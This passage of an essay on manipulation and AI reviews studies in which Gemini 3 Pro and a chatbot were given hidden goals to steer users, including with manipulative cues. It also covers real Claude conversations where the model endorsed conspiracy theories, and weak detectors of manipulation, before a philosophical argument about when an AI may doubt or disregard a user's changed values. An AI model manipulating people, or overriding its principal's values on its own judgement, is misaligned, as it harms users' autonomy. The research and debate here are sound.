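Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used the eight cues to study Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

People first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read static cards. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had told it to argue for one side.

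The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both kinds of chat. Under explicit steering, they also told it to use manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they didn't mention the cues and told it not to make up information or deceive anyone. The cards shown to the control group also favoured one side, so that group read something like the selected truths in version B.

Afterwards people gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up some of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a supply of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

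The table shows how many people changed their views, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers people who started opposed to the position they heard and ended up on its side of the scale. "Grew stronger" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
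|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: grew stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: grew stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: grew stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The model clearly beat the cards on policy and finance. On health, it beat them only when explicitly steered, and only at getting people to change sides. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it dull to talk to, and people did rate it as more repetitive on that topic. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

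The researchers then had a second language model look for the eight cues in every response from the policy studies. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering, where the model had been told to use these tactics, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where it hadn't. Yet the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes (the two kinds of belief change, the petition and the donation). Across all three subjects, they differed significantly on three of twelve outcomes, one in finance and two in health. The researchers scored cues only in the policy studies, so we can't tell whether more cues accompanied those three differences.

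The results also varied by country. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action or give up money, but fewer of them came to hold their existing view more strongly. An AI that inferred changes in people's views from how they used their money would have misjudged these participants.

### Why a count of cues says little about causes

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were correlated with a change of mind. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are tentative because the researchers tested many combinations without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck, and had to revise the results after finding an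 error in how they filtered the data.

Even if the correlations are real, they have several possible explanations. Guilt trips might put people off, or people who were already resisting might have led the model to use them. Maligning an out-group may be easier on topics where people are readier to change their minds.

The comparison between the two kinds of steering is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. On policy, 49% of opponents changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. Suppose explicit steering would win over everyone whom non-explicit steering would. Then 46 of every 49 people who changed sides under explicit steering would also have done so under non-explicit steering, and the chance that the instruction to manipulate made the difference for any one of them is about one in fifteen. The true figure could be zero,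 since the gap between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the cues are harmless. A model that makes people feel guilty may give them fewer facts, and the two effects could cancel out. An average could also hide a few people whom the cues affected strongly. And these were single conversations about policies, not six weeks of nightly calls. But the AI couldn't conclude from a transcript full of guilt trips that guilt had changed the director's mind. A transcript without cues would be just as inconclusive, since the model changed many minds in responses that contained none.

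### How far judges agree

All of this assumes that the scorer can recognise a cue. To check, Akbulut and colleagues first tested it on clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation and influence. It labelled 94.8% of the examples correctly. Of the responses it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue (precision), and it flagged 93.8% of all responses that contained the cue (recall).

They then tested the scorer on harder examples. For each cue, two people labelled each of up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the scorer had flagged, so the obvious negatives were left out. The scorer's accuracy on these examples was 57.3%, not much better than tossing a coin, and its precision was 69.9%.

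Finally, experts labelled a small number of the hard examples. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the scorer, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the scorer has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. That seems generous, since 0.15 is only slightly better than chance and it isn't clear that there was a shared idea of manipulation to capture in the hard cases.

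False alarms are also a problem when manipulation is rare. The researchers also generated conversations in which the model only helped a simulated user make up its mind, and the scorer flagged 1.9% of those responses. If all of these flags were mistakes, and one in a thousand responses in ordinary use is manipulative, the scorer would raise about twenty false alarms for every real case it caught.

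Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, did worse with a longer list. They wanted to label manipulative tactics while a conversation was still going on, using a set of 17 tactics that includes flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Two of them independently labelled 100 of a chatbot's replies, and they compared the results using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

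The two researchers' agreement scores, which correct for chance, ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. When a language model labelled the same replies, its agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106. If each judge flagged half of the replies, any two would agree on 50% of them by chance. In that case, the two researchers would have agreed on 68% to 74% of the replies, and the language model would have agreed with them on at most 55%. Smith and colleagues gave up on building a detector, and note that other teams have struggled even with datasets built for the purpose.

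They agreed much more closely when labelling what the users did. Three of them sorted users' messages into 16 kinds of response, such as asking for evidence, refusing a suggestion or asking for the other side, and reached an alpha of 0.82. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can agree about what is happening in these conversations and that "manipulative" is an unusually hard label to apply.

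The director's AI might therefore learn more from what she says than from what the advocate says. In Smith and colleagues' study, people who went along with the chatbot tended to change their views more. But the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation, and people who argued back may already have been harder to persuade.

### Telling people about the tactics

People cannot reliably tell when they are being manipulated. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model argued for one side throughout. When asked whether it had given them a balanced and objective view, participants still gave an average answer of 3.70 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering.

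Smith and colleagues tested what happens when people get help spotting manipulation. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

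Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This effect is far larger than researchers found when they told people about defaults, possibly because DISARM showed people both the chatbot's aim and how it was influencing them. But Smith and colleagues tested the whole interface at once, so they can't tell which part reduced the chatbot's influence.

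They also avoided having to detect manipulation. Since they controlled the chatbot, they had it plan each reply and record the intended tactic, and DISARM took its labels from those plans. The director's AI has no access to the advocate's plans.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to the same warnings about an honest one. If false labels work nearly as well as true ones, a shelter provider could protect its funding by labelling the advocate in version A a manipulator. Altay and Gilardi's study of news headlines gives some reason for concern, because labels made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

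### Distorted value judgements in real conversations

Experiments like these measure opinions about policies, funds and everyday advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted value judgements in real conversations with Claude. Since transcripts often don't show what users value or what they do next, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. A conversation had this potential if the user handed moral questions over to the AI. In some of these conversations, Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about.

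The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe potential to distort value judgements must be rarer still. All these problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval is poor evidence of healthy influence here, as it was for Alice and her diet.

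Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and had acted on them. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An AI could look for such regret, but people regret a message when they still hold their old values and can judge it by them, and the director no longer holds those values.

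The category of distorted value judgements has the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues count a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide her across many situations. This works when her values stay the same and one judgement departs from them. But the AI would have to know which set of values was really the director's before it could call her judgement about hens distorted.

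### When the AI sees only choices

Many AI systems never see a conversation. Suppose the director writes no message and just starts approving grants to animal charities. Her AI would first have to work out whether her values had changed or she was being inconsistent.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how inconsistent people's moral choices are when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise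 them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

On average, people gave a different answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the reversals, since people who took longer over their choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

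Keswani and colleagues also built a simple statistical model of each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each of the eight factors. The further apart two sessions were, the less similar their models were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). About half of the participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. Others kept using many factors, and some of these people changed the weights considerably from one session to the next. Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. AI models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

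Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a change in how someone chooses if it comes from reflection, experience or new values, and ignore it if it comes from tiredness, wandering attention or bias. But they couldn't tell from people's choices which kind of change had happened. People who came to rely on fewer factors may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers conclude that choices alone may never be enough to tell, and that AI systems will have to ask people for their reasons.

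Observing repeated decisions helps with part of the problem. Suppose that the director still put homeless people first and that noise would reverse her choice 20% of the time, the top of the range in the study. She might well approve one grant to an animal charity by accident. If each decision were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If she did approve five in a row over a few months, her AI could be fairly sure that something had changed.

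But the forger in version D would produce the same steady run of grants as the honest advocate in version A. Keswani and colleagues contrast real changes with random ones, and the effects of successful manipulation aren't random. An AI that accepted every stable change would also accept the one the forger caused.

Asking for reasons, as they suggest, would help in version D, because the director would cite the forged studies and the AI could look them up. It might not help in version C, because she might sincerely give the advocate's arguments as her own.

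### The European Union's definition

A legal definition might seem to spare the AI some of these judgements. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a version proposed in 2023, which sets four conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
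3. She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to her, another person or a group of people, or is likely to.

Akbulut and colleagues confirm that the Act's ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They chose a lower threshold of harm for their own experiments, partly because seriously harming participants would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

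The first condition excludes most of the foundation case because the advocate is human. It could cover him if he used an AI system to write his messages, and it might cover the video app in version F, although nobody at the company set out to manipulate the director. The third condition requires someone to show what the director would have decided otherwise, which is the causal question that counting cues can't answer.

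The law also requires significant harm, which excludes most of the remaining cases. A change in what somebody cares about usually doesn't cause the kind of harm the law covers. An app that made Finley obsessed with jazz would be legal unless the obsession made him lose his job or damaged his health. This is reasonable for a law that bans products, since regulators shouldn't pull an app from the market for changing someone's taste in music. But the director's AI couldn't treat an influence as legitimate just because it was legal.

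The harm condition isn't content-neutral either, because the proposed wording covers harm to other people but doesn't mention animals. If the director moved her money away from shelters, a lawyer could argue that homeless people had suffered significant harm. If the same methods had led the director of an animal charity to fund shelters, the hens would have lost out.

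## What a history of manipulation shows about the resulting values

Suppose the director's AI knows that the advocate manipulated her. It might reason like this:

1. Manipulation produced her new value.
2. If manipulation produced a value, holding that value doesn't reflect the person's own judgement.
3. She hasn't made the value her own since then.
4. If a value doesn't reflect her judgement and hasn't become her own, it has no authority for her, and anyone acting for her can set it aside.
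5. So the AI can set her new value aside.

She would need a further premise about her old value to justify going straight back to it.

Showing that the advocate manipulated the director isn't enough to establish the first premise, because his tactics may not be what changed her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Tonya's story in which she has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. His tactic may explain why she stays away this week, but it doesn't explain why she wants to be free of her partner, since she had already decided to leave. Similarly, if the director had drafted a plan for animal grants a year before she met the advocate, his tactics might explain her new urgency but not her concern for animals.

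Tonya may still have a complaint against Irving. He wants her to achieve what she wants, but Renzo thinks he still imposes an end on her because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether to pursue it. Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong because it breaks the terms of a relationship, and friends may owe each other more honesty than Irving showed. But neither complaint gives Tonya a reason to reconsider leaving.

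A person's values can also go wrong without manipulation. If a brain tumour changed what someone cared about overnight, she would have as much reason to distrust her new values as if brainwashers had instilled them. The second premise is therefore about damage to a person's judgement, and manipulation is only one possible cause.

### Bad origins and good values

Someone who dreams that a bridge is unsafe has no good reason to believe it, but an engineer may find cracks the next day. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The AI would commit it if it concluded that hens matter less than homeless people merely because the studies in version D were forged, since the forger may have been lying for a good cause.

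The AI can draw a weaker conclusion without committing the fallacy. If a neighbour says that a bridge is unsafe, that is normally some evidence that it is, because people who say such things have usually seen something. Once we learn that she dreamt it, we have no more reason to think the bridge unsafe than before she spoke, and no more reason to think it safe. A history of manipulation can likewise remove the evidence that a person's conviction would otherwise provide.

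The director's conviction could be evidence that hens matter more, and also that she would put hens first if she thought it over carefully while well rested and accurately informed. An AI that serves her can focus on the second possibility, which it can investigate without deciding whether hens do matter more.

Suppose that before she wrote, the AI thought there was a one in ten chance that careful thought would lead her to put animals first. A sincere order from her would normally make the AI almost certain that she had reached that view. If the AI then learned that the advocate's methods would have produced the same order whatever she would have concluded for herself, it should return to its estimate of one in ten, not drop to zero.

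This reply to the charge of genetic fallacy works only if the AI was relying on her conviction. If the AI has her notes and can see that she checked each step of an argument against things she has believed for years, it has evidence that doesn't depend on how the advocate got her attention. The reply is also weaker if his methods worked better on people who would have agreed with him anyway. If an advocate shamed a hundred donors and won over only those who already kept rescue hens, he would have treated all of them badly, but his success with a donor would still be evidence of what she cared about.

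### Whether she still decides for herself

Someone could accept all this and still say the decision belongs to the director. Dishonest advertising sways some voters in every election, and officials still count their ballots. A vote has authority because the voter is entitled to cast it, even if her reasons are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes an authority over oneself that doesn't depend on law or social position. Only the person herself can initiate her actions, so she has to treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even when following it is unwise.

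Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has less to do with autonomy than people suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her 2005 argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually count on them to use it. Second, a self-governing person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulative influence, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage in each other by methods that could fairly be called manipulative.

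Defenders of the link between manipulation and autonomy can reply that false information and pressure leave someone with a choice but make her less able to achieve her own ends. They can also say that the manipulation that lovers welcome isn't the wrongful kind. The first reply works well when a person's ends stay the same. The director's ends changed, but she presumably still had the general aim of spending the foundation's money based on real evidence, and the forger in version D frustrated that aim.

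Buss's example of love is harder to answer. Suppose a man pretended to enjoy hiking for the first three months of a relationship so that a woman would fall for him. His manipulation helped produce her love for him, but twenty years later that love doesn't count for less because of it, and hardly anyone would tell her otherwise. So premises 1 and 2 can be true of how a value began without settling whether it has authority later.

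Medical ethics suggests a different answer from elections. According to the encyclopedia, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. If a surgeon persuades a patient with an invented success rate, the patient's agreement doesn't count, even though the patient chose. The cases differ partly because an election has to end, whereas a doctor can ask again with the right figures. She would do that rather than act on the old consent form or on what the patient had wanted the year before.

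Deception also affects what a person has authorised. The entry on personal autonomy points out that someone who does one thing because she wrongly thinks it will avoid another may not have authorised what she is actually doing. If the director in version D moved the money to stop practices that the forger had invented, she didn't authorise spending it on nothing. In version C she knew what she was ordering. The AI so has a clearer reason to question the order in version D, although six weeks of shaming may have done more to change her.

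### Values installed overnight

Philosophers have mostly used much stranger, imagined cases to study how manipulation affects a person's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "global manipulation" to mean radically reprogramming all or most of someone's mental states, typically by brainwashing, brain surgery or supernatural means. Some philosophers compare its victims with people in a deterministic universe to argue that neither group has free will. "Ordinary" manipulation covers guilt trips, nagging and the rest of Irving's list. Few philosophers have explored how it relates to global manipulation.

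In one of Mele's examples, a dean has an academic named Beth brainwashed. The brainwashers give her the values of her colleague Ann, who works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth had valued many things above philosophy, for reasons she had refined over years. After the procedure, she happily stays late to review a manuscript. She and Ann now have the same relevant values, so if Ann deserves credit for working late and Beth doesn't, the difference must lie in how they got those values. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* describes another version as a prominent case in Mele's book. In it, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth, wakes up with a killer's values, and murders someone.

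Harry Frankfurt thought that history is irrelevant to moral responsibility in such cases. If a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well enough with the rest of his psychology, then "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, disagrees. He argues that someone is not morally responsible for an action if all of these conditions hold:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do that kind of thing.
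- She was morally responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, which she neither consented to nor was responsible for, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
- As a result, she either can't bring herself to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave her.

Sally meets all four of Mele's conditions, but the director doesn't. The director already found farm conditions regrettable, so her old values didn't rule out wanting to help hens. Her change took six weeks, and most of what she cares about presumably survived it. Her new value could still be suspect, though, because Mele offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Mele also doubts that Mike, a badly behaved little boy, deserves credit for a kind act after manipulators replace his values in his sleep, even though Mike is too young to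 meet the conditions.

Other philosophers find it harder to excuse these victims. Manuel Vargas thinks Beth would be responsible for evil acts even if she had evil values for only one day. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* defends the intermediate view that a sudden reversal of values might reduce a person's blame, but that we should explain away the intuition that it removes all blame.

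Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, also argues that responsibility comes in degrees. He thinks manipulation doesn't by itself remove Beth's responsibility but does reduce it, because she has less control over actions that come from values she had no part in shaping. He compares her with Carl, another of Mele's characters, who is trying to give up snacks and usually resists them. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl a medium-strength urge, and he eats a snack. Mele and Cyr agree that Carl can still be responsible. One could imagine a long series of cases with increasingly strong influences, from Carl's urge to Beth's brainwashing. Cyr doubts that responsibility drops from full to none at some point in that series.

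The director falls between Carl and Beth, so a view that allows for degrees suits her case better. But these philosophers ask whether someone deserves praise or blame, which doesn't settle whose wishes to follow. Suppose Beth had asked an assistant to get her out of the office by six every evening, and the morning after the brainwashing she tells it to stop. Cyr could give her a little credit for the extra work she does that night, but the assistant could still worry that by complying it was really obeying the dean.

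### Keeping the value after thinking again

If the director thinks it over next spring and still puts hens first, the third premise would be open to doubt. On one view, people govern themselves when their actions fit what they want or value on reflection. Her approval would then be enough for self-government, however she came by the value.

The usual objection is that her approval may be part of what changed, as Alice's was when she stopped worrying about her diet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the regress this threatens. We could ask whether she approves of the standards behind her approval, but the same question would arise about that approval, and so on. Some philosophers try to stop the regress by requiring that her reflection be free from manipulation and similar obstructions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's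 *Autonomy, ethical* calls this "procedural independence" and notes that anyone who requires it has to spell out what it involves.

Mele's longer story about Beth, which Cyr discusses, suggests a partial answer. The brainwashers left alone what Beth has always valued most, and a year later she has come to embrace her new values on reflection because they support it. Mele thinks that by then she can be responsible for acting on them. Cyr objects that it isn't clear why she couldn't have embraced them on the first day.

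After a year, Beth knows what a life of long days in the office is like. On the first day, her only reason to expect to enjoy it came from her new values. She can now also judge that life by her experience of it, which the dean's team didn't install. The year matters on Cyr's view too, because he holds that her responsibility is low on the first day and grows as she reflects on her values and shapes them.

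This suggests a way to limit the regress for ordinary manipulation. The AI only needs to certify those of the director's standards that the manipulation could have affected. In version D, the forger gave her false evidence but didn't change her standards of evidence. If she learns about the forgery, reads some genuine studies and still puts hens first, her approval is worth about as much as anyone's.

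Version C would be worse if the nightly calls convinced the director both that she should be ashamed of her budget and that only a callous person would reopen the question. She might then reaffirm her value every month without examining it. The cult could do the same to Elsa by teaching her that doubts about jazz are a sign of spiritual weakness.

So it matters which standards the director uses, and whether she could reach the opposite answer. The AI could compare how she defends the new priority with how she assessed grants before the calls began. If she used to ask what each pound achieved and now treats that question as heartless when it concerns hens, the calls may have changed her standard along with her values. If she asks the same questions of both causes and can say what would change her mind, her approval deserves much more weight. Her approval would also count for more if the calls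 had stopped, because six months of reflection isn't very independent if the advocate is still phoning her.

Global manipulation may leave no unaffected standard for judging the new values. If the brainwashers had replaced everything Beth cared about, she couldn't have judged her new values by any of the old ones. It seems too harsh to say that the new Beth can never make those values her own, even after twenty years of living by them and revising them. But if she can, then values can become hers even though manipulators supplied every standard she started with. Cyr's gradual view makes this easier to accept, since he thinks ordinary people also start from values they didn't choose.

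### The value she had before

The director may also have been manipulated into her old priority, homelessness, perhaps by a fundraiser who used guilt and a misleading film twenty years ago. If manipulation permanently removes a value's authority, her old value has none either, and the AI can't defend going back to it just by pointing out that the advocate manipulated her.

Going back to a person's earlier values isn't always an improvement, even when the manipulation is recent. David Brink imagines a woman called Fig whose psychosis prevents her from responding properly to reasons, until manipulation that bypasses her agency restores that ability. Brink uses the case to argue that she is responsible for killing someone afterwards. It also shows that a person can be in a better position to judge after manipulation than before it. Nobody acting for Fig should go back to what she wanted during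 the psychosis just because she didn't choose her recovery.

Looking further back for a value that nobody influenced wouldn't work. An AI that discarded every value with a doubtful origin would eventually be in the position of a toddler, whose values came from her parents and her temperament. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), Michael McKenna argues that small children get their first values by dumb luck, and that how they got them doesn't affect whether they are a little bit responsible for acting on them. Mele thinks it can matter. He imagines manipulators giving a kind little boy, Mickey, a rascal's values overnight, and thinks it would be unfair to blame him for being nasty the next morning. Mickey hadn't fully chosen his old values, but he had already begun to learn from the consequences of his actions and to adjust.

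Adults' values also change in ways they don't control. Marcela Herdova argues that major changes of character are transformative experiences, which people can't rationally choose for the reasons that would justify them. She concludes that these changes affect responsibility much as manipulation does. Cyr largely agrees. He thinks a wicked man who has a sudden religious conversion deserves less credit for his first good deeds than someone who worked to become good. That may be right about credit, but it would still be strange for the convert's accountant to keep donating his money to the causes he used to support. If values had authority only when people controlled how they began, hardly anyone would have authoritative values.

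A better defence of the director's old value would be that she had lived with it for years, questioned it and kept it, as Beth had with her life outside philosophy. The AI would need some evidence of this, since people can hold a prejudice for fifty years without questioning it. If the director funded shelter mainly because her predecessor did, and never thought much about alternatives, her old value may be no better founded than her new one. Both values would then be doubtful, and the AI would have no reason to prefer the old one just because she held it first.

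### Doubting, re-examining and disregarding

If manipulation probably helped to produce a value, the AI has a reason to doubt that the person would hold it on reflection. That reason is stronger when more of the value came from the manipulation. The AI has almost no reason to doubt Tonya's decision to leave her partner, but it has a strong reason to doubt the director's order in version D if the forged studies were most of what the director had read.

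Most ordinary manipulation also gives the person herself a reason to re-examine the value, since she usually still has standards the manipulator didn't change. In version D she needs to know that the studies were fake. If she keeps the value after considering this properly, the forgery is no longer a reason to doubt it.

The AI would need to know much more to disregard a value altogether. It would need to know that the person holds the value only because of the manipulation, with no support from anything else she cares about, and that the manipulation has damaged her judgement so badly that asking her to think again would be pointless for now. Sally meets this standard on the morning after her values change, and Elsa might while the cult controls whom she meets and what she reads. The director doesn't seem to meet it in any version, although version C would come close if the calls had left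 her unable to consider the question at all. Even if Elsa meets it, the AI would be justified in disregarding only her new love of jazz and whatever else the cult had instilled, and it would need to reconsider once she was out of the cult's control.

In version C, the director already knows about the calls, so there may be no new fact for her to consider. She needs some time without the calls. If she still puts hens first several months later, and defends that choice by the standards she applies to the rest of the foundation's work, the calls are no longer much of a reason to doubt her value, though she can still resent what the advocate did to her.

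## Whether an AI can act on the distinction

The director's message is identical in all six versions, so her AI can treat them differently only if it learns something about the six weeks. The table shows what the main accounts imply. "Yes" means the account would classify the influence as manipulative, or would give the AI a reason to doubt the new value.

| Account | A: open argument | B: selected truths | C: nightly shaming | D: forged studies | E: farm visits | F: video feed | What the AI would need to know |
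|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberation at all | No | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | Whether she thought about it |
| Non-rational input | No | No | Yes, unless the shame was fitting | No | Yes, unless her reaction was fitting | Probably | Which feelings were fitting |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless she expected a one-sided case | No | Yes | No | Yes | What she noticed, and what she could easily have found out |
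| Loss of control | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, if deception counts | No | Perhaps | Who directed the process, and whether she could have stopped it |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | No | Yes, if he thought the missing facts relevant | Yes, if he thought her shame excessive | Yes | No | No | What the advocate believed |
| False factual premise | No | Yes, if the selection misled her | No | Yes | No | No, if the clips were accurate | Whether her premises are true, and how much rests on them |
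| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | What it cost her to refuse |
| Use of a weakness | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the calls wore her out | No | No | Perhaps | Whether she could still reject a bad argument |
| Failure to track reasons | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | How often the method works when its conclusion is wrong |

Version A passes in all nine rows. Only the last row flags both C and D unconditionally, and it depends on success rates that nobody can measure for questions of values. Several other rows depend on facts that are just as hard to get.

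For the rows on false premises and pressure, the AI mostly needs ordinary facts, such as whether the studies exist and how often the advocate rang. Those two checks would catch C and D without flagging A or E, but they would probably miss F and might miss B. Forgery and nagging have little in common, so the AI may not need a single line between manipulation and everything else.

### Doing without a definition

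In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, D'Ambrosio estimates that the literature contains about twenty definitions of manipulation. After critics objected to his own, he concluded that philosophers use the word for several closely related concepts, which give the same result in most ordinary cases but different results in borderline ones. If he is right, two people who disagree about the video feed may both be correct about the concept each has in mind.

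Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition of manipulation is adequate. *An Elusive Concept* describes someone who, on an ordinary morning, sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself, tells his small daughter that dressing quickly would prove she is grown up, and sends a colleague an exaggerated excuse for being late. Cohen considers all of these acts manipulation, and argues that philosophers can't explain manipulation by comparing it with rational persuasion, deception, coercion, or any combination of them.

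In a later chapter Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that a set of criteria governs the word but none of them is necessary. He lists ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
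- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- whether people would normally expect little influence in that setting

The more of these features a case has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. Cohen also thinks that people recognise manipulation by something like perception, and that this determines which combinations of features count as manipulation.

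That account describes fairly well how people use the word, and it explains why they disagree about the video feed. It helps the director's AI less, because at least four of the ten criteria concern the influencer's purposes, which the AI can't see and which the app in version F doesn't have. The feed would therefore look less typical of manipulation than the forgery, however much it had changed her, but that doesn't mean there is less reason to doubt the value it produced. Recognising manipulation also doesn't settle what to do about it. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so, and an AI that objected to every case of it would be objecting very often.

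In *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*, Barnhill suggests that when someone calls an online influence manipulative, we find the particular feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. An AI could follow this advice. Her examples are political, but the method also suits the foundation. The AI could tell the director "Two of the studies he gave you don't exist", which the director can check, instead of "He manipulated you", which invites an argument about what counts as manipulation.

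Her approach leaves some hard questions. Someone still has to decide whether leaving out the shelter's results was a problem, and using a different term doesn't make it easier to judge whether the director's shame was fitting. But the AI can report the features it is sure of before the others are settled.

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Sophie Gibert (2023) makes a related proposal, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference. Otherwise it may be perfectly acceptable. *Manipulation in Work and Play* sets out this view before criticising it. Gibert thinks most philosophers are mistaken in trying to say what is wrong with manipulation without mentioning any other wrong. On her view, a saleswoman does nothing wrong when she shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties look cheap, and neither does a basketball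 player who taunts her opponent into taking risky shots.

Gibert treats another case differently. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. W. Jared Parmer, in his reply, finds this ad hoc because Gibert offers no general theory of which rights against interference people have. He also doubts that arguments about rights are easier to settle than arguments about definitions. If people have a right against manipulation itself, as Cass Sunstein proposes in a 2025 work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, we still need to know what manipulation is.

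A short list of rights would still be useful to the AI. The director has some claim not to be misled, which covers version D and perhaps B, and some claim to be left alone once she has asked to be, which may cover C. But these rights concern what the advocate owed her, so the AI can't use them to judge whether her new value is sound. An advocate who passed on the forged studies in good faith might not have violated any of her rights.

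### Whether anyone can specify manipulation

AI designers may need a more precise concept of manipulation than philosophers do, because designers want to train systems that avoid manipulation even when it would be advantageous. Stuart Armstrong argued that designers may be unable to specify manipulation without specifying much of what people value.

Armstrong's argument starts with a well-meaning AI that wants to explain something important to a person less intelligent than itself, so it simplifies, leaves out details, emphasises what will help and plays down what would only confuse. A clever manipulator would do the same, and could do so using only true statements. Armstrong thought the one remaining difference was whether the listener ended up understanding the situation better. But designers who reward an AI for producing understanding are rewarding it for putting people into a particular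 state of mind, which was their original worry.

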